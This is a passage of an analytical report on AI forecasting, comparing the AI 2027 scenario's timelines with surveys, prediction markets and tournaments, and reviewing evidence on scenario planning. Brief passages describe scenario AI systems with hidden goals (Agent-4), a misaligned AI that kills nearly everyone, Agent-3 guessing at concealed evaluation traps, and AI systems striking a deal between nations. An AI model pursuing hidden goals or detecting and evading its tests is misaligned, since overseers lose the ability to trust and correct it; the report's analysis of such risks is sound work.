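The mid-2026 update shortened the group's estimates slightly. It relies most on a new measure, how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes them twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in the spring of 2028. But Kokotajlo treats a speed-up of 1.04 as a rough lower limit on what AI provides today. If the gain starts at 0.04,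 it takes about 44 months to reach 19, which gives a date in early 2030.

Kokotajlo has become somewhat more confident because this method gives nearly the same answer as two others, which use task length and company revenue. The pace of *AI 2027* so far also points to a similar period, between mid-2027 and early 2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method. They acknowledge they may have subconsciously favoured their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

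### Ten steps at 80%

A detailed story is unlikely to come true even if its dates are reasonable. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The chance of the whole path is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If each step has a 90% chance, it is about 35%.

Lifland's estimates show how quickly a story's probability falls as details are added. He recalls giving perhaps a 10–20% chance to the particular goals the AI develops in the story, and he puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50%. Together, these figures suggest a chance below 10% that both happen, before accounting for the theft, the leak or the vote.

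People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a vague one. This is a mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy, because two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional analysts about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those asked about a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave it a higher probability than those asked about a break for any reason.

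Good writing can make the problem worse. Alexander rewrote several drafts of *AI 2027* to make it more engaging, and Lifland says that a scenario feels more real to people than an abstract argument. That helps people take an argument seriously whether or not it is sound. Collier told Kokotajlo that parts of the story felt like science fiction. Kokotajlo agreed that a full story is much less likely to be true than a few specific claims, and said he writes stories to complement ordinary forecasts, not replace them.

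An unlikely story can still be mostly right. If the ten steps are independent and each has an 80% chance of happening, the chance that at least eight of them happen is 68%. A strategist can also plan for part of the story. A safeguard that becomes useful after the first three steps has a 51% chance of being needed (0.8³), whatever happens in the other seven. For example, better security at AI companies would be worthwhile if China tried to steal a model, even if no committee ever voted on Agent-4.

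Writing a story can also change what its author believes. Kokotajlo says that when he works through a possibility he had dismissed, he sometimes finds that every step makes sense, while other possibilities turn out to have plot holes he can't fix. Stories help people who disagree about an abstraction such as "fast takeoff" find out whether they are imagining the same thing.

However, an author who chooses the most likely event at every step will produce a story with too few surprises. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. It is not the most likely outcome in any month, but it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. He thinks the team probably should have included more events of this kind, though critics could then have attacked each one as far-fetched.

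### What the archetypes would add

Both endings are mainly transformations. Despite its name, the slowdown ending doesn't fit the discipline archetype, because superintelligence arrives only four months later than in the race ending and soon remakes the economy. The race ending also begins as a transformation, with cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, but it becomes a collapse for humanity when people die out, while AI and its robots go on to settle the solar system. People can't reverse the changes in the race ending. In the slowdown ending, the small group that controls the AI perhaps could, but most people couldn't.

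*AI 2027* leaves out any future in which AI progress levels off, or in which a society limits AI for decades. Its governments consider war but avoid it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the changes they describe in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. At the slowest pace, a transition that takes one year in the story might take five, which would leave time for at least one American presidential election and perhaps for a treaty.

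Lifland gives slower takeoffs less attention because they are harder to analyse and people will have more time to respond to them. That is a reasonable way to choose a single story, but a government that read only *AI 2027* would prepare for a crisis lasting months and might neglect a slow loss of jobs or influence.

The Government Office for Science's five scenarios cover a wider range of futures than *AI 2027*, but in less detail. In Take-Off, for example, the leading AI system has hidden goals, and a department can ask whether its policies would still work in such a world. *AI 2027* shows how people might discover those goals. OpenBrain has about ten researchers with relevant experience who are allowed to study Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, it brings in several dozen outside experts, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 and find that their answers contradict one another. A government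 could prepare for this by giving outside researchers security clearance before a crisis. But *AI 2027* gives readers no reason to plan for the slowing progress and market correction described in Slow Burn, another of the British scenarios.

Stories by other people could provide the missing breadth. Kokotajlo's group offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternatives to *AI 2027*, but Lifland was disappointed with the entries. The ten endings by the Centre for Future Generations cover a wider range of outcomes, including two in which progress levels off. But the centre sought informal feedback from projects such as *AI 2027*, so any agreement between the two sets may not be independent.

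### Playing out the branches

Role-play can produce branches that a single author wouldn't think of, because each player decides for only one side. In the game Intelligence Rising, players act as the leaders of governments and AI companies. They choose which policies to adopt and technologies to develop, and facilitators work out the consequences. Groups that start from the same position can therefore reach very different endings.

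In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. They found that races to develop AI were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial for reducing catastrophic risks. Players repeatedly made international agreements but had trouble keeping them. Cybersecurity was very important, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

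Theft and a sudden leak are turning points in *AI 2027* too, but in that scenario American officials reject Chinese proposals, and the two countries' AI systems eventually arrange the first deal. The games suggest another branch, in which people negotiate an agreement before superintelligence exists and then struggle to keep it. That branch would be more useful to diplomats, who could work on making the agreement last.

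These findings are impressions from people who ran the games, and the players' choices had no real consequences. All 43 games also shared a basic design, so any assumption in the rules about how AI develops would affect every result. If half of the games ended in disaster, that wouldn't mean the real chance of disaster was 50%.

### Stories that change what they describe

In May 2025, the US vice president, JD Vance, told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause. The committee in the story's race ending has the same fear. But Vance may have already held this view, so the interview doesn't show that the story influenced him.

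There is more evidence of its effect on people who work on AI. Lifland says the story attracted far more attention than he expected and drew people into AI safety. But one reader in *AI 2040 Plan A thread* suspects that much of the group's later story is too strange to convince policymakers, citing "acausal trade", a kind of cooperation between parties that can't communicate.

A story about a close race could push governments to race harder, as Predd and colleagues' exercises suggested. It could also make the events it describes less likely, if its "race" ending alarms officials into protecting whistleblowers and requiring outside checks on new models. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they aim for predictive accuracy, but they also hope to help steer events towards a better future. These aims can conflict, because if people heed the warning and prevent the events, the prediction will look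 wrong.

In mid-2026, the group clarified that its forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. A government-imposed slowdown would therefore not prove the forecasts wrong. Stating this assumption makes the forecasts clearer, but it also means nobody could score them properly after a slowdown.

Stories about AI may affect AI systems. Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors think this helps explain why ideas from science fiction turn up in the behaviour of real models. *AI 2027* and the many discussions of it are now part of that text. Developers could remove such material from the training data, but this might not help. In the story, OpenBrain removes every mention of the traps it uses to test its models, but Agent-3 still guesses that they might exist.

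## Probabilistic forecasts of AI compared with scenarios

The dates in *AI 2027* began as roughly one person's median estimate. Most other published forecasts of AI combine many people's judgements or extend a measured trend, and give a probability or a date without a story. Sarma and colleagues reviewed the main methods in early 2026 and concluded that the general movement towards earlier dates is real, but that nobody has shown any method to be reliable for AGI.

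### Where the probabilities come from

The simplest method is to ask people who know the technology and report the median answer. AI researchers understand how the systems work, but few have practised forecasting. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 old predictions about AI timelines and could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts. They also noticed that predictors tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction.

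Forecasting tournaments put many precise questions to the same people and score their answers. The scores show who forecasts well, at least on questions that resolve within a few years. Tournaments often include superforecasters, people who were unusually accurate in earlier tournaments.

On prediction platforms such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and change it when news arrives. The platform combines the forecasts into a running median. Prediction markets use prices instead. A contract that pays £1 if an event happens and trades at 30p implies a probability of about 30%. Prices are a poor guide to the probability of distant events. If a trader can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract certain to pay £1 in 24 years is worth only 39p today, so its price would imply a 39% chance of something everyone knew would happen.

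Compute-based models start from physical quantities. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra produced the most influential one, Biological Anchors, for Open Philanthropy. It uses the human brain to estimate how much computation a human-level system might need, then projects when cheaper chips, better algorithms and larger budgets would make that much computation affordable. Tom Davidson extended the approach in 2023 by including the effect of AI on the speed of AI research.

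Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and how much this matters depends on how fast AI training runs grow. Suppose two estimates of the computation required differ by a factor of 1,000. If the largest training runs quadruple in size every year, they will reach the higher estimate about five years after the lower one. If budgets reach a limit and growth slows to 40% a year, the gap will be about 20 years.

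Trend extrapolation needs fewer assumptions. METR, for example, found that the length of software tasks AI could complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and a forecaster can extend that trend. But forecasters can't foresee a breakthrough or a plateau by extending a trend. AI companies may also train their models for the tests that forecasters use, which would make scores rise faster than general ability.

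### How the estimates have moved

In Katja Grace and her colleagues' survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 a year later. Metaculus forecasters moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Cotra's model originally gave about 2050, and versions with updated trends give about 2030. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, but it judged none of the forecasts especially reliable.

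The newest figures still differ by decades:

| Forecasters | When they answered | Target | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (Grace's survey) | Autumn 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
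| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | September 2027 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | General AI | November 2030 |

Sarma and colleagues treat the shift towards earlier dates as one of the more robust signals because independent methods agree on it, but these methods are only partly independent. Survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all saw the release of ChatGPT and read one another's forecasts. A steady shift in one direction is also a sign of past error. Good forecasters should be about as likely to move a date later as earlier, because if they expect to choose an earlier date next year, they should choose it now.

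The institute's panel doesn't fit the pattern neatly either. Its experts gave a later median in 2026 than Grace's respondents gave in 2023. Because different people were answering a different question, the later median doesn't show that experts have become more cautious, but it does make the trend harder to interpret.

### What changes when the wording changes

Grace's respondents put the full automation of labour 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence. The dates should be close together, because a machine that can do every task can do every job. Most of the gap probably comes from what people imagine when they read "task" and "occupation". Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to full automation also requiring deployment, but Grace and her colleagues asked when machines could be built to do every job better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used them. Even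 with the definition held constant, asking the question differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

For its 2026 question, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI also had to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. But a footnote to the same announcement sets no cost limit and uses a higher human benchmark, defining AGI as outperforming the top human on the vast majority of such tasks.

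The headline date of 2050 also assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% around 2057. These overall figures are approximate, because multiplying the medians from separate questions may not give the median of the experts' combined forecasts.

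The experts were forecasting whether more than half of the panel would agree that AGI existed, not whether it would exist. This format lets organisers ask about things that are hard to measure, but the answers are easy to misread. For example, an expert might predict that 25% of the panel will say in 2030 that AI progress was rapid. That 25% isn't a probability of rapid progress, because the expert may be certain that progress will be moderate and that a quarter of the panel will still call it rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute made a mistake of this kind in its first report on the panel. It later revised the report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The blogger titotal published a full explanation of the error.

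### Too slow on tests, too fast on people

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the best public test of long-range AI forecasters so far. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists, who answered 172 questions and tried to change one another's minds. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions to resolve. Four were about AI, and participants gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

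| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A yes-or-no forecast of 2.3% for the Olympiad result would have a Brier score of 1.91, where the worst possible score is 2. The experts' 8.6% would score 1.67, which is hardly better. But the same participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they didn't simply underestimate technology in general. In 2024, machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

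Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. Many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules.

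Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt that had a similar result. Forecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH between 2021 and 2023, and superforecasters were furthest off. Machine learning researchers' forecasts improved in the second year, but superforecasters still predicted slower progress than occurred.

People who expect rapid AI progress have done better on forecasting tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses forecasts from 421 people, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

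| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, coding | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
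| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The underestimate of revenue is surprising in such an optimistic group. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold.

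The group also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. It gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The group's average Brier score was 0.515, slightly worse than if it had answered 50% each time. Three questions are too few to say much about the forecasters, but forecasting benchmark scores accurately is a different skill from judging what those scores will lead to.

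Metaculus, which has a longer record, reviewed its 64 resolved yes-or-no questions on AI and reported a Brier score of 0.207 for its community. Metaculus counts only the "yes" term, so the score is 0.414 on the scale used here, compared with 0.5 for always answering 50%. The improvement is modest, though even a perfectly calibrated crowd scores poorly on questions whose true chances are close to even. In Metaculus's simulations, a crowd whose probabilities were exactly right would still have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The community did better on questions about quantities, with an average error score of 0.096, compared with 0.172 for treating every outcome as equally likely.

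Metaculus users have predicted AGI itself too early at least once. By mid-2023 they expected weakly general AI in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. A year earlier they had expected it in October 2042. January 2026 passed without the event, and in July the Metaculus median was 3 September 2027. The *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, from the same team, puts actual progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

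The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is too new to have a proper track record, but early signs suggest that it underestimates the pace of AI progress. Its median forecast for the length of software tasks AI could complete at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. The institute reports that METR had already published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed in May. The same experts gave an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. That is about 1.4 doublings from 3.1 hours, so AI would get there by early 2027 if these tasks follow the older trend of doubling every seven months.

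The panel's medians also hide wide disagreement. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and a quarter gave 30% or less. Either outcome would give one of these groups a bad Brier score, 0.98 or worse for the low group if the answer is yes and 1.31 or worse for the high group if it is no.

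Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and overestimated how quickly people would react. Revenue is the main exception, and an important one because it depends on customers finding the systems useful. A strategist could reasonably move a typical expert's dates for test results earlier, but has much less reason to do the same for forecasts of public concern or new laws.

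### Are the four archetypes equally likely?

Dator writes that in the long run "all four generic forms have equal probabilities of happening", and that no scenario is the most likely. Taken literally, this is a forecast of 25% for each archetype, so it should be possible to score it.

With four possible outcomes, the Brier score adds four squared gaps. Compare Dator's forecast with one that puts 55% on a favoured type and 15% on each of the others:

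- Equal weights, whichever type comes: (0.25 − 1)² + 3 × (0.25 − 0)² = 0.75
- The 55% forecast, if the favoured type comes: (0.55 − 1)² + 3 × (0.15 − 0)² = 0.27
- The 55% forecast, if another type comes: (0.55 − 0)² + (0.15 − 1)² + 2 × (0.15 − 0)² = 1.07

If the favoured type occurs with frequency *q*, the second forecaster's average score is 0.27*q* + 1.07(1 − *q*), which is below 0.75 when *q* is above 40%. The second forecaster can therefore be quite overconfident and still score better than the first. The break-even point is always halfway between 25% and the probability given to the favourite, so a forecaster who gave 97% to one type and 1% to each of the others would need to be right more than 61% of the time.

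Hines and his colleagues' study of old scenarios is the closest thing to a real test. Of the 25 domains whose scenarios had run their course, 24 had ended in a single type, most often new equilibrium (9) and least often the baseline (3). A forecaster who put 55% on the baseline every time would have averaged a score of 0.97. Even putting 55% on new equilibrium, the most common result, would have averaged 0.77, slightly worse than equal weights. A forecaster who knew the exact proportions in advance would have scored 0.72.

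This supports Dator more than his critics might expect, but only weakly, because the researchers' judgements were so subjective and their types differ so much from his. They also studied industries and public services, which can collapse while the rest of society carries on.

Equal weights are a worse guide to the near future. Predicting no change did well in the tournament, which suggests giving continued growth a probability far above 25% over the next year or two. The weights also cannot stay equal for long if the other futures tend to last. If society has a 2% chance each year of leaving continued growth for good, the probability of still being in it falls to 25% after about 69 years and then keeps falling.

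The number also depends on how a planner divides up the future. The planner might split transformation in two, according to whether people can still reverse AI's major decisions. If the planner then treats all five types as equally likely, each gets a 20% chance, and the total for transformation rises from 25% to 40% although nothing in the world has changed. Dator would say that his four types come from real differences in belief about how the world works. That is a reason to keep them separate, but it doesn't show that they are equally probable.

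### What it would take to score the archetypes

Nobody can yet score any of this for advanced AI, because there is only one world and no agreed date on which to judge it. Even if the 55% forecast were exactly right, it would take about 44 independent cases to distinguish its advantage clearly from luck.

The archetypes also overlap. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, AI transforms the economy and then kills almost everyone, so supporters of two different forecasts could both claim success. To prevent this, an organiser would have to fix a date and a set of tests that give exactly one answer. For example, a panel of judges might ask these questions in 2050 and stop at the first "yes":

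1. Has the world's population or its output per person fallen by a third from its peak without recovering? If so, count it as collapse.
2. Do enforced limits keep AI well below what developers could otherwise build? If so, count it as discipline.
3. Does AI do most of the work that people were paid for in 2025? If so, count it as transformation.
4. If none of these is true, count it as continued growth.

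The order of the questions determines how overlapping cases are classified, but that order is somewhat arbitrary. A world in which AI stays under a treaty cap and still does most jobs would count as discipline, but it would count as transformation if the second and third questions were reversed. Lowering the first threshold from a third to a tenth would raise the forecast probability of collapse even if no one's view of the future changed. A long stagnation would count as continued growth because it fits none of the other categories. If everyone died, no judges would be left to classify the outcome.

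These tests also leave out much of what Dator cares about. A society that limits AI because it values human work and one that does so under military occupation would both count as discipline. The organiser could add a question about people's reasons, but then the judges would have to interpret a whole society's motives.

A more charitable reading is that Dator was giving a rule about how to divide attention. He goes on to say that people should consider all four futures "in equal measure and sincerity". His workshop instructions also ask each group how probable its future is, which he would have no reason to ask if he already took the answer to be 25%. Most people first imagine a continuation of the present, so a workshop that divided its time by perceived likelihood would spend most of it on what participants already expected. Equal time is a sensible correction, and even if a future never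 happens, the group has spent only an afternoon on it.

### Whether to put numbers on scenarios

Decisions about how to spend money, unlike those about how to spend workshop time, can depend on probabilities. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million and would save £100 million if society collapsed, but has no other benefit. It is worth buying if the chance of collapse is above 10%. A government that believed Dator's 25% would buy it, and one that put the chance at 2% would not. A government given scenarios without probabilities would still have to decide, but could not work out from them whether the safeguard was worth buying.

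Sarma and colleagues partly defend planning without numbers. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would demand preparation. Governments often plan this way, but calling a scenario "plausible" is already a rough judgement of its probability. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan and not for an invasion from space because they think the war is much more likely. Writing down a range, such as 5–20%, would let their colleagues challenge that judgement.

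Futurists have a stronger case when they criticize the questions forecasters ask. Forecasters prefer events they can score, which is why much of the record concerns benchmarks. To count as weakly general on Metaculus, an AI system must be able to explore all 24 rooms of the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, among other requirements. This makes the question easier to settle, but an AI system could change the economy without anyone testing it on that game.

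The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave an average of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The last two figures add up to a 35% chance of level 9 or 10, but this total doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, because the scale measures only the size of the impact. An AI that cured most diseases and one that ended civilisation could both reach level 10. Strategists need to tell these outcomes apart, and the scenario archetypes do this better.

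Forecasters could address this complaint by asking better questions, such as whether a government will have shut down a widely used AI system against its developer's wishes by 2030. The outcome would be some evidence of whether people remain in control, and it would be fairly easy to judge. So the complaint applies more to the questions forecasters have tended to choose than to the use of probabilities.

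The danger of false confidence is harder to remove. A figure such as "17% by 2045" may look like a measurement when it is closer to one person's hunch. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-run questions and their views on long-run risks, so picking out the best short-run forecasters does not show whose estimates for 2100 to trust. Sarma and colleagues add that independent researchers have not systematically reproduced or stress-tested the influential compute-based models.

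Verbal forecasts can hide disagreement. One of the tournament's questions for 2030 is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. Both groups could have called it "unlikely" and thought they agreed, yet a £10 million precaution that would save £200 million if this happened is worth buying at 9% but not at 1%. Planners can also check numerical forecasts against what happened. The superforecasters did badly on AI progress up to 2025, so planners should give their 1% little weight.

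Forecasters are right that spending decisions need probabilities, but a planner often only needs to know whether a probability is above or below the point at which a safeguard pays for itself. For an archetype decades away, no one can honestly give more than a wide range. If the whole range lies on one side of the break-even point, narrowing it wouldn't change the decision.

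## Evidence on whether scenario methods improve judgement

Scenario planning became popular long before anyone tested it. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using it. Yet *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning influenced managers' judgement, all with students as participants.

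A common argument for scenarios is that planners fail to imagine what could happen, but planners can also take what they have imagined too seriously. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) illustrates the first problem with the attacks of September 11, 2001, when policymakers failed to foresee that airliners could be used as weapons. Investigators called this a "failure of imagination", and Brookings considers the problem particularly acute for wars fought with AI.

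### Probabilities that add up to 158%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises on political experts for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had them imagine ways Canada might break up and Japan's economy might develop. Econlib (2006) reports that before the exercise, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should when exactly one outcome must happen. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen.

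According to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, the effect was greater for specialists than for well-informed outsiders, and greater for scenarios of change than for ones in which things stayed the same. Adding detail made it worse. It was also greater for "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, than for "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, even though foxes are normally the better forecasters.

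Rescaling the probabilities to total 100% doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an expert starts with an 80% chance that Canada stays together and a 5% chance for each of four ways it could break up. After imagining the break-ups in detail, the expert raises each to 19.5% but keeps the 80%, for a total of 158%. Dividing everything by 1.58 restores the total to 100%, but the chance of a break-up is now 49% instead of 20%. Canada stayed together, so the expert's Brier score would worsen from 0.08 to 0.49. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs who learned of their error tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had given after the exercise.

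The evidence that scenarios reduce accuracy is limited. An exercise that makes change seem more likely will look harmful wherever nothing changes, but it might have helped experts forecasting the Soviet Union's future in 1988. However, assigning mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to 158% is an error regardless of what happens.

Tetlock had more success using scenarios to reduce hindsight bias, people's tendency to remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were. Exercises about actual past conditions moved experts' recollections partway back to what they had predicted. A team reviewing its AI strategy could try similar exercises, since people who now find ChatGPT's success obvious may not have expected it.

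### Experiments with students

Schoemaker published the first of the three student experiments in 1993. MBA students estimated figures related to a strategic issue of their choice, such as a company's profit margin, and gave a range around each estimate. They widened their ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. Schoemaker attributes this to scenarios using one bias, such as the conjunction fallacy, to counter another, such as overconfidence. The same mechanism could explain Tetlock's totals.

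Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found that psychology undergraduates who used scenarios became more confident than a control group in their 50-year forecasts of, for example, world population and Chicago's murder rate. Schoemaker found the opposite, which Phadnis and colleagues suggest may be because he had no control group or because his students knew more about what they were forecasting.

Neither result shows whether the students' judgement improved. Wider ranges are better if someone's 90% ranges contain the true figure only half the time, but if they already contain it 90% of the time, widening them makes the forecasts less informative.

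The third experiment, by Meissner and Wulf (2013), studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. Phadnis and colleagues report that scenarios reduced this bias and that the students rated their own decisions more highly. The reduction in bias is the more useful finding, because people are poor judges of their own decisions.

But wording can also affect the scenarios themselves. Crawford (2021), in *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases*, gave volunteers more or less threatening versions of short business descriptions, then tested their thinking during stages of scenario planning. Even very small changes in the information could bias their thinking in several ways. A briefing that began "America's lead in AI is shrinking" might therefore produce different scenarios from one that began "America leads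 in AI", even if both were true.

### Thirty-year investments in transport

To test people with relevant experience, Phadnis and colleagues ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, which wanted advice on infrastructure for the next 30 years. The participants included company owners, transport executives and government planners. They completed a questionnaire a few days beforehand, spent the morning on one scenario and completed the questionnaire again. After lunch they heard about all the scenarios and completed it a third time.

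In the first two workshops, participants said whether the agency should make each of about 15 investments and how confident they were. By the end, they had changed their recommendation or their confidence in 55% of their judgements in the first workshop and 69% in the second. But their average confidence in the second workshop barely moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%. In the first workshop, the share of recommendations in favour of investing fell from 80% to 73%.

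The morning scenario influenced the direction of the changes. In the second workshop, when participants changed their view of an investment that their group had found useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were favourable. For investments that the group had found wasteful, 69% were unfavourable. This result is partly circular, because the participants' own votes determined what counted as useful. People were also much less likely to change the judgements they had been most certain of. In the first workshop, they changed about 36% of these and roughly 70% of the others.

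In the third workshop, 27 experts chose among four investment strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure. Support for the least flexible strategy, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, while support for the two most flexible rose from 20% to 34%.

None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted everyone's advice. People often change some answers when they complete a questionnaire twice, and a day of ordinary discussion might have had the same effect as the workshops. The statistical test for the third workshop treated the 351 answers as independent, though each expert gave 13 of them, so the evidence is weaker than it appears.

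A more flexible choice isn't always better. Suppose a specific project is worth 10 in the future that planners expect and nothing in any other, while a flexible fund is worth 7 in every future. The fund is better only if the expected future has less than a 70% chance of happening. The agencies were planning for 30 years, so nobody will know until the 2040s how well their experts chose.

### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

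The best evidence on accuracy comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research group that Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In an experiment described in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014), the group randomly assigned people to about 45 minutes of training in scenarios, about 45 minutes of training in probability, or no training. From September 2011 to April 2012, participants then forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams.

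Scenario training made forecasts more accurate, and probability training improved them further. The table gives simple averages of the Brier scores for the three ways of working, on questions open for at least a month.

| When people made the forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
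| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Most of the benefit of scenario training came in the first week, which makes sense because imagining what could happen is most useful before much evidence has arrived. But the differences are small, and the pattern could be due to chance.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed a smaller group from the same year, 384 people who had each attempted more than 30 questions. Scenario training improved their scores by 11% and probability training by 10%, with no significant difference between the two. The smaller sample may explain why this result differs from the earlier one. Given the spread of scores in this group, a trial needs about 70 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.04, roughly the improvement from training. It needs more than 1,100 per condition for the same chance of detecting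 a difference of 0.01 between two kinds of training. Chang and colleagues had between 113 and 152 people per condition, while Mellers and colleagues had over 500.

The scenario training taught people to challenge assumptions, identify causes and consider best and worst cases, as an ordinary workshop might. It also taught them to make probabilities add up to 100%, avoid predicting too much change and give a 95% range of outcomes. These last three lessons address the errors Tetlock had found earlier. The result therefore supports scenario thinking combined with such lessons, but is little evidence about workshops where participants never estimate probabilities. From the second year the group combined the two courses, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to later improvements.

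In the fourth year, trained forecasters labelled the reasoning behind their forecasts. Those who cited comparison classes (sets of similar past cases) had an average error score of 0.17. Those who cited "wildcards", the label closest to scenario thinking, averaged 0.40, and untrained forecasters averaged 0.49. Only comparison classes had a statistically significant link with better accuracy. That link may exist partly because questions with good precedents are easier to answer.

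Teamwork helped at least as much as training. In the last week of a question, untrained people in teams scored 0.22, compared with 0.31 for untrained people working alone (lower is better). Scenario workshops also bring people together to talk, so a fair test would compare them with an equally long discussion without scenarios.

### What researchers usually measure

Researchers often study scenarios without testing anyone's judgement. Barnett and colleagues' review of computing papers identified five purposes for scenarios: learning what people need, helping marginalised groups imagine technology, prompting ethical reflection, anticipating risks, and exploring how people might react to a technology before its launch. Some of these are worthwhile even if nobody's forecasts improve. But researchers can't know whether they have anticipated risks successfully until they compare their scenarios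 with what happens.

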